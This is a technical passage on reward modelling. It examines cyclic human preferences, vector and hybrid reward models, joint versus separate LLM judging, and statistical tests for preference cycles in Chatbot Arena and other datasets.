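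Rajkumar and colleagues prove that two numbers per answer can produce every set of majorities except those in which some answer beats, or loses to, all three members of a cycle. With four answers, this rules out 16 of the 64 possible sets. The restriction also makes it easier to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities. That problem is computationally hard in general, but for majorities that two numbers can represent, an ordinary sorting procedure followed by a check of each rotation of the sorted list solves it in about n² steps for n answers.

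The problem of the dominant answer is what led Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, to add a score back to the vectors. In their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are

r(A) − r(B) + (the product of the two vectors)

They prove that the vector model alone can represent a cycle together with an answer that beats all its members if and only if the vectors have at least four numbers. With four, the first pair can represent the cycle while the second pair acts as a score. They also claim that for any fixed length, some cycle can't be represented together with such a dominant answer, but their proof doesn't establish this. They space the cycle's members evenly around a circle, repeat the same two numbers in every pair, and show that no vector for the dominant answer then works. But the same cycle would fit into a single pair, leaving the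 other pairs free for the dominant answer, as in their own four-number construction.

The results of Rajkumar and colleagues do imply a corrected version of the claim. For any fixed vector length, the vectors can represent some larger pattern of majorities by itself, but not together with an answer that beats every answer in it.

In the hybrid model, the dominant answer only needs a high enough score. If A, B and C have scores of 0 and the vectors above, and D has a score of 2 and the same vector as A, then D beats A with a probability of 88%, B with 95% and C with 76%. The vector part can never exceed 1 in this example because all the vectors have length 1, so an answer that leads by 2 in score is always favored. However, Huang and colleagues clip the scores to a fixed range, and the gate in their trained model can enlarge the vector part, so whether a score can override a cycle depends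 on the clipping range and the gate.

If scores and vectors can take any size, the hybrid can represent every table on four answers with three numbers per answer, where vectors alone need four. This is because one can always choose scores for the four answers so that the remaining log-odds satisfy the equation above. Longer vectors could express anything the hybrid can, since a score is equivalent to one more pair of numbers with the second held constant.

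The trained model's two parts can be read as measuring how transitive and how cyclic people's preferences are only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, the product of an answer's vector with the average vector works as a score. In one trained hybrid, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half the length of a single vector, so part of the ranking had evidently moved into the component meant for cycles.

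### Tests on constructed cycles

To test whether training produces such representations, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rates each answer on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to one prompt that form a cycle when a different criterion decides each comparison. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. They made four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four criteria.

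Both models started from Gemma-2B, a small language model, and trained for 50 passes over the data. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, or 67%, and the Bradley-Terry model came within about five points of that limit on three of the datasets.

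The result shows that ordinary training can find vectors that represent cycles when the labels contain them, but not that the vector model would discover cycles in natural preferences. Every triple in these datasets is a cycle, so any two of its comparisons determine the third, and a model could learn that regularity. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training dataset, using different comparison pairs, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on new prompts.

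Nor do the cycles belong to any single way of judging. Each criterion ranks the three answers consistently, and the cycle comes from changing the criterion between comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles can also occur when the criteria stay the same, and they give two examples. In one, three answers about an arts centre in Mississippi have these ratings:

| Answer | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
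|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

C has the highest total. It beats B on three of the four criteria, and beats A on two while losing on one. Compared with each other, A and B win two criteria each. The supposed cycle, A over B over C over A, depends on the suggestion that some evaluators might prefer B to C because B at least discusses the right institution, while others might prefer C to A because C is thorough. That would be disagreement between evaluators, and the example includes no votes. In the other example, about a school cooking competition, the totals and the criterion-by-criterion comparisons don't form a cycle either.

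Huang and colleagues extended the test with a fourth answer that outperforms the other three on the chosen criteria. Three of the six pairs involve this dominant answer, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to 75% and then towards 100%. A model that has learned only that the dominant answer wins gets three pairs right and guesses the other three, so its expected accuracy is 75%. The hybrid finished this stage sooner than a vector model with four numbers and reached a higher final accuracy. A vector model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, in line with the equation above.

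### Gains on benchmarks that contain no cycles

Both groups then trained their models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model prefers the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues also used the harder RewardBench 2, which checks whether a model picks the best of four. The table gives average scores in percent for the vector length that did best.

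| Benchmark and base model | Tested by | Bradley-Terry | Vectors | Vectors and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | Huang and colleagues | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
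| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | Huang and colleagues | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The most striking gain, 7.4 points on the 2B model, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison. Most of the change came from the Bradley-Terry baseline, which scored almost five points higher in their experiments. A difference in the training loss may explain this. Zhang and colleagues divided the vector model's log-odds by 0.1 during training, which makes the loss respond more steeply to the model's outputs, but the Bradley-Terry loss as written in their paper doesn't include this factor. Huang and colleagues used it for every model.

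On RewardBench 2, the hybrid beat the better of the two older models by 1.23 points with the 2B base and 0.85 with the 8B base. In mathematics it did worse than Bradley-Terry on both, by more than four points on the 8B base. Huang and colleagues highlight its results in the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct. Scores in that domain move in steps of 0.98 points, which corresponds to 102 test items, so the hybrid leads the best alternative there by a single item on each base model.

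None of these gains can come from representing cycles in the test data. RewardBench has one pair of answers per prompt, so the comparisons form no loops and some score function would get all of them right. RewardBench 2 has more answers per prompt, but it only separates good answers from bad ones, so a score of 1 for every good answer and 0 for every bad one would be perfect. A scalar reward model that falls short on these benchmarks has learned the wrong scores. If vectors do better, they must have helped the network learn more from the training pairs or generalize better to new prompts.

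Cycles could still have an indirect effect, as in the earlier example where match-ups between concise, thorough and friendly answers were spread over different prompts. But these benchmarks mostly pair a correct or safe answer with a flawed one, so there is little reason to expect many such cycles.

More mundane differences between the models are large enough to explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues trained the 2B model with and without the gate and the fixed vector length. Among the versions with two numbers per answer, the averages ranged from 80.33 to 81.80. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with vector length. It was 80.33, 80.43, 82.29 and 81.00 with two, four, six and eight numbers. Huang and colleagues found similar swings on RewardBench 2. Removing the fixed vector length from the 8B hybrid raised its average from 70.67 to 71.25, and removing the gate from the 2B hybrid lowered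 its average from 57.63 to 56.49. Neither paper reports how much these averages vary between repeated training runs, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret.

One could test whether a trained vector model uses its extra capacity by having it compare three or more answers to each prompt and calculating the cyclic component of its log-odds. If that component were close to zero, the model would in effect be giving each answer a single score, and the vectors would only have helped it train better.

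### Reward models with several outputs

Many reward models output more than one number per answer, but most still can't represent a cycle because they combine those numbers into one before comparing the answers.

ArmoRM predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then takes their weighted sum. Huang and colleagues point out that such a model remains transitive, because the weighted sum is itself a single score. This is still true if the weights depend on the prompt, or if the model combines the ratings in another way, such as taking the lowest. Separate ratings may make the score easier to interpret or correct, but they don't expand the set of preferences the model can represent.

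Makhijani and Ugander's majority vote among criteria compares two options on each attribute and then combines the results. It can produce cycles from three attributes but not from one. Another approach is to let the weights depend on the pair. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower, 2020) treats systematic intransitivity as rational choice in which the options on offer determine which features stand out. A reward model of this kind could read each answer alone, list its features, and choose the weights only once it has both lists. It could then represent the preferences of the dictionary buyers who stop noticing a torn cover when the numbers of entries differ greatly.

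Mean-and-variance heads, which distributional preference learning uses, lie in between. Such a model outputs an average value m and a spread s for each answer, and treats a person's valuation as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. If the draws for two answers are independent, then

P(A over B) = Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √( s(A)² + s(B)² ) )

A majority always prefers the answer with the higher mean, so these preferences never form a cycle. But a single score per answer can't reproduce the probabilities. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, B has a mean of 0.9 and no spread, and C has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. Then 51% prefer A to B and 96% prefer B to C, but only 63% prefer A to C, because A divides opinion. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 96% to prefer A to C.

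The formula divides a score gap by a distance, as in the moderate utility model, but the distance depends only on each answer's spread, or how divisive it is, not on how similar the two answers are. This limits how the formula can handle near-copies. With two similar short answers and two similar long ones, the choice within each pair can be sharp when the means are close only if all four answers have a small spread. Choices between a short and a long answer with the same gap in means must then be sharp too.

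A model can represent cycles if it outputs a distribution of values for each answer and that distribution can take any shape. The four dice described earlier are an example, with each die's faces giving the distribution for one answer. These cycles still satisfy the triangle inequality, because every set of draws puts the answers in a consistent order. If a developer ranks answers by their mean, or by their mean minus a penalty for spread, instead of comparing the distributions, each answer has one score again and the cycles disappear.

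## Does reading both answers together help a model find small differences?

If two answers differ in one detail, a joint pairwise model can compare that detail directly. A scalar reward model has to score each answer separately, and accurately enough that the difference between the scores reflects the detail. A network may be unable to compute scores that precisely, even when scores that rank the answers correctly exist. Reading both answers together could therefore help even when the preferences contain no cycles.

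### One wrong date

Suppose two 800-word biographies of Marie Curie match word for word, except that A correctly dates her first Nobel Prize to 1903 and B dates it to 1904. Suppose also that 60% of people prefer A, because some raters check the date and the rest choose at random. The log-odds of 60% are about 0.4, so A should score about 0.4 points higher than B.

Each score from a scalar model contains some error. If the errors in two scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of s√2. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in a date, and the correct date should raise the score by 0.4. With s = 1, the model ranks the correct version higher in only 61% of such pairs. It would need an s of 0.2 to reach 92%.

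Suppose two 800-word biographies are identical except for one year. In a joint model, the tokens of the second biography can attend to the matching sentence in the first. Because the rest of the text is the same, the model only has to judge which year is right, not how good each biography is overall.

### Shared errors cancel

This argument assumes independent errors, which is a poor assumption for near-copies. If a scalar model overvalues bullet points, for example, it adds the same unwanted amount to both biographies, and the difference is unaffected. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of

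s √(2(1 − ρ))

This is the formula for correlated noise in people's impressions, applied to a network's errors. With s still at 1, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors on the two answers raises the share of correctly ranked pairs from 61% to 81%, and a correlation of 0.99 raises it to 99.8%, even though the individual scores are no more accurate.

A reward model's errors on two nearly identical answers are plausibly highly correlated. If the answers differ only in a year, a network that reads from left to right computes identical vectors for every token before the year, and the later vectors differ only because of the year. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that small reward models use mostly the same neurons for chosen and rejected answers. This is weak evidence for shared errors, because the paper measured the neurons' activity rather than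 the errors in the scores.

A joint model therefore beats a scalar one on near-copies only if its error is smaller than s√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.14 in the last example. Joint reading also can't make up for missing knowledge. If the network never learned when Curie won the prize, it can't determine which answer is right, even if it finds where they differ.

A scalar model can still misjudge the effect of the date itself. The last token's vector has to reflect one year among 800 words, and the network may lose that information before it gets there. Zang divided prompts and answers into ten stages and measured a scalar model's attention to each. In correct decisions, attention grew steadily, while in wrong ones it jumped towards the end. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that scalar models sometimes give too little weight to earlier details. Rounding can also erase a small difference.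 Many networks compute in a 16-bit format that has no numbers between 10 and 10.0625, so scores of 10.01 and 10.02 would both round to 10.

Training on pairs of near-identical answers can reduce these problems. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the two updates largely cancel wherever the network processes the texts in the same way. The remaining update changes how the network responds to the date. A scalar model can therefore learn from side-by-side labels which small details matter, if the training data contains enough pairs that isolate them.

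### Where the other answer should help most

A scalar model's errors on two answers become less correlated when the answers make the same claims in different words. If A tells Curie's life in chronological order and B arranges it by topic, the model's errors about structure, tone and length no longer match, so they cancel less. A joint model could find the sentence about the prize in each biography and compare the years. It would still have to estimate how much people care about the arrangement, and it would make some errors in doing so. Its advantage should be largest when the answers differ in one way that people care about and in many ways that they don't.

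The other answer can also supply missing information. Suppose someone asks what to take for a hangover. A recommends paracetamol, and B adds that it can harm the liver in combination with alcohol. A scalar model that reads only A has to infer the missing warning, while a joint model can find it in B. A scalar model with enough medical knowledge would give A a low score without reading B, but reading B makes the problem easier to detect.

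Knowing only that two answers disagree does not help a model choose between them. Suppose a model reads two solutions to a mathematics problem separately and gives A a 70% chance of being correct and B a 60% chance. It then learns that they end with different numbers, so at most one can be correct. If their errors are independent, A's chance falls to 48% and B's to 31%, but A is still the better choice. Reading the solutions together changes the choice only if the model can find where they diverge and tell which step is wrong.

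### Scalar and joint models with the same training data

Testing whether reading both answers together helps requires a scalar model and a joint model that share a base model and training data. In an early comparison on summaries by Munos and colleagues, the joint model predicted about 78% of human choices and the scalar model about 76%. Dong and colleagues' joint model was clearly better than their scalar model on mathematics and coding problems, but about equal on ordinary chat.

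Ye and colleagues trained joint and scalar reward models from Qwen2-7B on human labels, with about 120,000 comparisons for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. Their accuracies differed by 0.2 points in each domain, and the joint model was more accurate only in code.

Some more recent comparisons use images. *You Only Judge Once* compared joint and separate scoring of answers to questions about images and videos, using two 4-billion-parameter base models. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained models to judge pictures of vehicles in generated driving scenes, and both models used the same frozen image network.

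| Comparison | Task | Separate scores (%) | Joint reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | summaries | 76 | 78 |
| Ye and colleagues | creative writing | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | mathematics | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | code | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| *You Only Judge Once*, Molmo2 base | images and video | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| *You Only Judge Once*, Qwen3-VL base | images and video | 63.0 | 65.1 |
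| *ReinDriveGen* | vehicle pictures | 91 | 95 |

The results in *You Only Judge Once* differ by task in ways the averages don't show. With the Qwen base, separate scoring was better by 2.3 to 4.1 points on three benchmarks of paired answers about images. Joint scoring was better by 6.8 points on paired answers about videos, and by 6.9 and 9.2 points on two benchmarks that involve picking the best of four answers. With the Molmo base, joint scoring was better on all six benchmarks, by 3.5 to 24.1 points.

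These gains may come from differences in training as well as from attention across answers. About 35% of the training records ranked more than two answers. The joint model learned to pick the best answer from the whole list, while the separate scorer used the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares two answers at a time. Their training therefore differed most on lists, which may be why joint scoring did so well at picking the best of four. Other design choices matter too, since the paper's main joint model on the Molmo base averaged 71.2%, more than six points above the joint model in this comparison.

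The comparison by Ye and colleagues is the cleanest of these for text, and it showed no benefit. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model notices small differences. In the Curie example, a model that prefers the correct biography in 61% of such pairs agrees with 52% of individual labels, and a model that always prefers it agrees with 60%. If one test pair in ten is of this kind, the large improvement from the first model to the second adds less than one point to overall accuracy.

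Studies of "pairwise" training often concern the kind of label, not how many answers the model reads at once. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) discusses whether to train on comparisons or numerical ratings. In the studies it cites, comparisons worked better for mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

When Ye and colleagues trained a judge to write a rationale about both answers before its verdict, it reached 72.4% in creative writing, about three points above a scalar model and a joint model that wrote no rationales. In mathematics and code, its lead was less than one point and not statistically significant. The joint model without rationales did no better than the scalar one, so reading both answers together doesn't explain the three points by itself. Unlike the other two models, the judge also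 learned from its own correct and incorrect judgments and kept the language model's original output layer instead of using a new scoring layer.

A judge can also reason about one answer at a time. Jian and colleagues trained such a judge, PaTaRM, and a scalar reward model on the same data. PaTaRM writes criteria for the prompt and the answer, evaluates the answer against them and gives a score. The table shows accuracies in percent for the versions built on Qwen3-8B.

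| Test | Scalar model | Judge reading one answer |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 86.3 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench, chat | 96.4 | 87.7 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 82.0 | 87.8 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.2 | 74.7 |

RM-Bench includes versions of its answers in different styles and sorts the pairs into three difficulty levels. On the hard pairs, the judge scored 18.5 points higher than the scalar model while seeing only one answer at a time, and with Qwen3-14B it led by 16.8 points. Part of the gap came from the scalar model getting worse in training, since the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 62.8% on the hard pairs as a judge. The scalar model's failures on hard pairs evidently don't show that a model has to see both answers.

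PaTaRM's training does use both answers, although the judge evaluates each one separately. The judge writes several evaluations of each answer. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns a reward if its score is higher than the rejected answer's average score, and an evaluation of the rejected answer earns one if its score is lower than the preferred answer's average.

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for generated and edited images, where two edits may both follow the instruction and differ only in realism. They first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula, but it kept rising as the two scores moved further apart, so training drove the scores towards the ends of the scale. They replaced it with a reward that stops growing once an evaluation's score is far enough on the correct side of the other image's average score. They chose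 about 4,000 pairs with both large and small score gaps, so that the judge would also train on close cases.

*CE-RM* (2026) reports that its four-billion-parameter judge, which reads one answer at a time, did better overall than larger judges that compare two. Other teams built those judges with different base models and data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading. A controlled test would compare four models trained on the same data, one for each combination of reading one answer or two, with or without written reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained all but the judge that reasons about one answer at a time. Jian and colleagues trained only the two that read one answer.

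### When comparison makes judges worse

Reading both answers together also draws a model's attention to differences that shouldn't matter. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had the same language models judge pairs of answers both by scoring each answer separately, with the higher score winning, and by reading both and picking one. They used 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench and 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives accuracies in percent.

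| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate | Ordinary pairs, together | Adversarial pairs, separate | Adversarial pairs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9 | 96.1 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 88.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Every judge did better on the ordinary pairs and worse on the adversarial pairs when it saw both answers together. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than chance on the adversarial pairs when it saw both, so it must have been drawn to the polished answer. GPT-4o's score fell much less, by 1.9 points, or six pairs. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and we can't tell from these results whether the effect persists in current models.

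One adversarial prompt asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications, and the other describes a single robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was given both answers together, it preferred the list for its breadth. When it analysed each answer separately first, it noted that the list went beyond the one example requested, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

When the judges chose the wrong answer, they had often found the relevant difference but given it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts on the adversarial pairs, and 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge preferred.

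The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the model analyse each answer separately and then compare the two using both analyses. It raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini. In a control condition, the model wrote the same kind of individual analyses but with both answers in view. Accuracy was 37.6% and 68.7%, so for these two judges most of the benefit came from hiding the other answer during the analysis. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. On ordinary questions from another benchmark, MT-Bench, PrePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini by about three points each.

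In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) introduced superficial differences into answers that followed every formatting instruction in the prompt. They had GPT-4 rewrite the answers to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any instruction. Four open-weight models then judged how well both versions followed the instructions. When the models scored the answers separately, 85% to 93% of the pairs got identical scores. When they compared the answers directly, they called only 2% to 7% of the pairs a tie, although the prompt allowed ties and included an instruction to ignore length. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* gets a similar instruction about length but can't call a tie, so it has to pick a winner even when two answers are equally good.

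In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and rewrote the one the judge had rejected, in one of three ways. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when it compared the two answers directly, but only 9% of the time when it scored them separately. The rates were similar for all three kinds of rewriting.

A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never switch, so a low rate of switching doesn't by itself show good judgment. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which one answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or all three. Direct comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers also made the faulty answer assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. Separate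 scoring stayed about as accurate as before, so it did respond to real faults. But breaking a formatting instruction is a bigger fault than getting one date wrong in 800 words, and the experiment doesn't show that separate scoring would catch the wrong date.

When two answers share most of their content, reading them together lets a judge concentrate on what differs. This may explain why joint reading can both help and harm, since the difference could be a date or a confident tone. A judge that scores each answer separately can compare it only with the instruction, so violations of the instruction stand out more, and an answer doesn't look worse because the other is more polished.

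Scalar reward models don't necessarily share this robustness. Most of the judges in these experiments followed a prompt, while a scalar reward model learns from side-by-side labels. If the annotators favoured confident or wordy answers, it can learn to reward both traits even though it reads one answer at a time. When Ye and colleagues artificially biased the training data, their judge with written rationales picked up less of the bias than the scalar model.

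### A test of attention across answers

The comparison by Ye and colleagues comes closest to isolating attention across answers, but even there the models also differ in what they output.

A stricter experiment could put both answers into one input and train two copies of a network with the same output layer and loss. The tokens of each answer could attend to the other answer in one copy, while a mask would block that attention in the second, where the output layer would combine one vector from each answer. Both copies would receive the same text and could compare the answers in the output layer, but only the unmasked copy could compare them passage by passage.

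The test pairs should also vary in how much wording the two answers share. One set could contain copies that differ in a single fact, another could contain paraphrases that differ in the same fact, and a third could contain answers of equal quality that differ only in tone. If the argument about shared errors is right, attention across answers should help much more with the paraphrases than with the copies, where it should help little. The third set would test whether this attention also makes the model prefer one tone over another.

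## Does human preference data need more than a single score?

The clearest evidence would come from prompts that have three or more answers, labels on every pair of those answers, and many labels per pair. If only two of three pairs are labelled, the labels can't form a cycle, so some set of scores always fits them. Each pair needs many labels because single votes often form cycles by chance. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, with 60% of people preferring A to B, 60% preferring B to C and 69% preferring A to C. If three people each judge a different pair, their votes form a cycle 22% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes on each pair only lowers this to 19%.

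### How many votes it takes to find a cycle

Evidence of a majority cycle among three answers requires three pairwise majorities, each clearly above 50%. If people are evenly split on a pair, the share of n votes that goes to one answer has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, or 5 points for 100 votes. With 100 votes per pair, a 60% majority is two standard errors above an even split, so testing all three pairs takes 300 votes.

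Even that is optimistic. When 60% of people prefer an answer, a sample of 100 votes shows less than 60% about half the time, so all three links would pass in only about one attempt in eight. Finding the cycle in four attempts out of five takes about 300 votes per pair. Narrower majorities cost far more:

| True majority in each pair | Votes per pair to put it two standard errors above chance | Votes for the triple | Votes for the triple to succeed four times in five |
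|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 36 | 108 | 310 |
| 60% | 100 | 300 | 900 |
| 55% | 400 | 1,200 | 3,600 |

One triple also isn't enough to estimate how common cycles are. If 2% of triples contained a cycle, a random sample of 150 triples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 300 votes per pair, that sample would require 135,000 votes.

A cheaper test uses one vote per pair, from three different people, on many triples. Suppose a score orders the answers A, B, C, and let p, q and r be the probabilities that people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The chance that three votes form a cycle is

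pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r

This chance falls as r rises. Under any increasing rule, r is at least as large as p and q, so the chance is highest when r equals the larger of the two. The formula then simplifies to r(1 − r), which never exceeds 25%. If the votes made clearly more than 25% of triples cyclic, no increasing rule applied to a single score could explain them.

Condorcet's three equal groups would give 33%, and about 110 such triples would be enough to tell 33% from 25%. But ordinary triples lower the average. If one triple in ten were of Condorcet's kind and the rest gave 15%, the overall share would be 17% and the test would miss the Condorcet triples. The test is therefore useful mainly for answers that people find hard to choose between.

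### What public datasets contain

None of the datasets that Bakshi and colleagues describe fits this design. On Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, and each prompt gets one vote on one pair of answers. In PRISM, 1,396 people each rated up to four answers to their own prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Those ratings put the answers in an order, so a cycle can't appear, and nobody else judged the same answers. MultiPref has four raters for each of its 10,461 comparisons, far fewer than 100.

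The 177,467 human comparisons of summaries come closer in one respect, because they include several summaries of the same post. They cover 21,462 posts, with about eight comparisons each. The collection is larger than the 135,000 votes in the example above, so a project of the same size could have tested for cycles by concentrating its labels on a few hundred posts.

Developers spread labels thinly because a reward model has to work on new prompts, and a first vote on a new prompt improves it more than a thousandth vote on one triple. Finding cycles takes many votes on the same triple, so data collected this way is of almost no use for finding them.

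### A test on votes between models

Researchers can get hundreds of votes per pair by treating each language model, rather than each answer, as the item being compared. Xing did this with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models have only 31 independent differences, so the log-odds for the 74 pairs had to meet 43 conditions for the Bradley-Terry model to hold.

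The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, but sampling noise would produce some cyclic component even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. To estimate how much, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, simulated votes from them 2,000 times with the real number of votes per pair, and calculated the cyclic share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of simulations. The observed 4.2% was high enough to reject the Bradley-Terry model at the 1% level (p = 0.008), and a separate likelihood test gave almost the same result.

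The misfit is small. The best Bradley-Terry scores have a log loss 0.0034 bits per vote higher than the observed win rates, and Xing estimates that about 0.0013 bits of that gap remain after allowing for noise. (Predicting a fair coin flip has a log loss of one bit.) Xing's approximation for small log-odds relates the remaining loss to the size of the cyclic component and implies a typical error of about 0.09 in the log-odds, or about two percentage points in the predicted win rate for a close contest.

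The result also depends on how one counts ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win, the p-value on the same pairs rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once the data included sparsely compared pairs. Half-wins pull every win rate towards 50%, which may dilute a real effect.

Xing's simulations also treat votes as independent, but real votes may come in clusters, for example because one visitor votes many times. In a larger Arena dataset from 2023 and 2024, Bakshi and colleagues found that results varied around their fitted odds with 1.71 times the variance expected from independent votes. Some of the extra variance may come from a real pattern that their model leaves out. If much of it comes from clustering, Xing's simulations understate the noise and the p-value of 0.008 is too small.

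### Rejecting Bradley-Terry is not finding a cycle

The test checks only the Bradley-Terry condition on loops, so it does not support Xing's description of the result as a rejection of every scalar score. That condition can fail even when a single score would fit every probability under another increasing rule, and even when the majorities follow a perfect order.

In the Arena data, no single triangle of models stood out. The log-odds around the most extreme one summed to about three standard errors from zero, which is not unusual given how many triangles Xing examined. The evidence against a single score comes from the total over all the loops, so we can't tell from it which models, if any, form a majority cycle. The most extreme triangles tended to include closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4. Votes between related models are more decisive than their scores imply, and this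 alone would make the log-odds around a triangle sum to something other than zero, even if every majority preferred the higher-scored model.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, did find a majority cycle in early Arena data. They treated each of about 33,000 conversations as a ballot on two of 20 models and applied several voting methods to the results. One method picks a group of joint winners when no single model beats all the others, and near the bottom of the ranking it picked a group of three:

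- gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes.
- RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat chatglm-6b by 20 votes.
- chatglm-6b beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy by 2 votes.

A two-vote margin is weak evidence however many people voted, since two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If one voter had picked gpt4all-13b-snoozy instead of chatglm-6b, the two models would have tied and the cycle would have disappeared. In the win counts and margins that Lanctot and colleagues publish, four of the 1,140 triples formed by the 20 models are cyclic, and all four include the contest between these two models. Apart from two ties, the other majorities all fit one order, with GPT-4 ahead of its 19 rivals.

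Chance can easily explain so few cycles. If three models were equally good, their observed majorities would form a cycle a quarter of the time, and several models near the bottom of this ranking were close to equal. A convincing cycle would need a clear margin in all three comparisons, or a second set of votes that produced the same cycle.

### Do vector models predict Arena votes better?

If stable cycles shaped the votes, a model that can represent them should predict new votes better. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with a version of the General Preference Model that gives each language model a vector and allows for ties. They also tested a model with correlated noise and one with a separate multiplier for each pair. They tuned each on validation data, then measured how well it predicted a random fifth of the votes, votes on pairs of language models left out of the fit, and later votes.

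None of the three lowered the loss by more than 0.2 millinats per vote compared with plain Bradley-Terry scores. (A millinat is a thousandth of the natural-log unit used to measure training loss.) Plain scores have a loss of about 1,050 millinats, so the improvement was at most about 0.02%. The flexible models did worse than plain scores on pairs they had not seen.

The result on unseen pairs is more informative. If models had a few stable strengths and weaknesses that combined like rock, paper and scissors, a vector model could learn each model's vector from some of its contests and correctly predict the others. The vectors made those predictions worse, so they had probably fitted noise in the training votes.

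A correction with only six parameters did better. It used family labels to adjust both decisiveness and the rate of ties, and gained 0.96 millinats on random votes from the larger dataset. About 0.91 of that came from the tie adjustment. On the decisive votes between related models, adjusting decisiveness alone gained 0.29 millinats. So the data contains departures from one score per model that help predict new votes, but a model with hundreds of parameters didn't learn them from votes alone.

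These tests can't show that the cyclic component is zero, because log loss hardly changes when a prediction near 50% is off by a point or two. Xing's estimate of the remaining misfit, converted to the same units, is only about 0.9 millinats per decisive vote. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different votes and treated ties differently. Both results are consistent with a misfit that is real but too small, or too irregular, for a vector model to capture.

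The MultiPref dataset would allow a cleaner test of cycles between models. It compares six models in every combination, with randomly assigned pairings and about 2,000 decisive ratings for each pair of different models. If the ratings were independent, a majority of 52.3% would be two standard errors above chance. The real precision is lower because four raters judge the same two answers. Bakshi and colleagues used these ratings to estimate decisiveness, but the same data could also be used to test all 20 triples of models for cycles.

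### What votes on models can say about answers

The Arena tests pool votes over many prompts and many people, while a reward model compares answers to one prompt. Pooling can create a cycle that exists on no single prompt. Suppose coding, essay and mathematics prompts are equally common, and voters rank three models in a different one of Condorcet's three orders for each kind of prompt. The pooled votes then form a cycle, but a scalar reward model can still represent these preferences because its scores can depend on the prompt.

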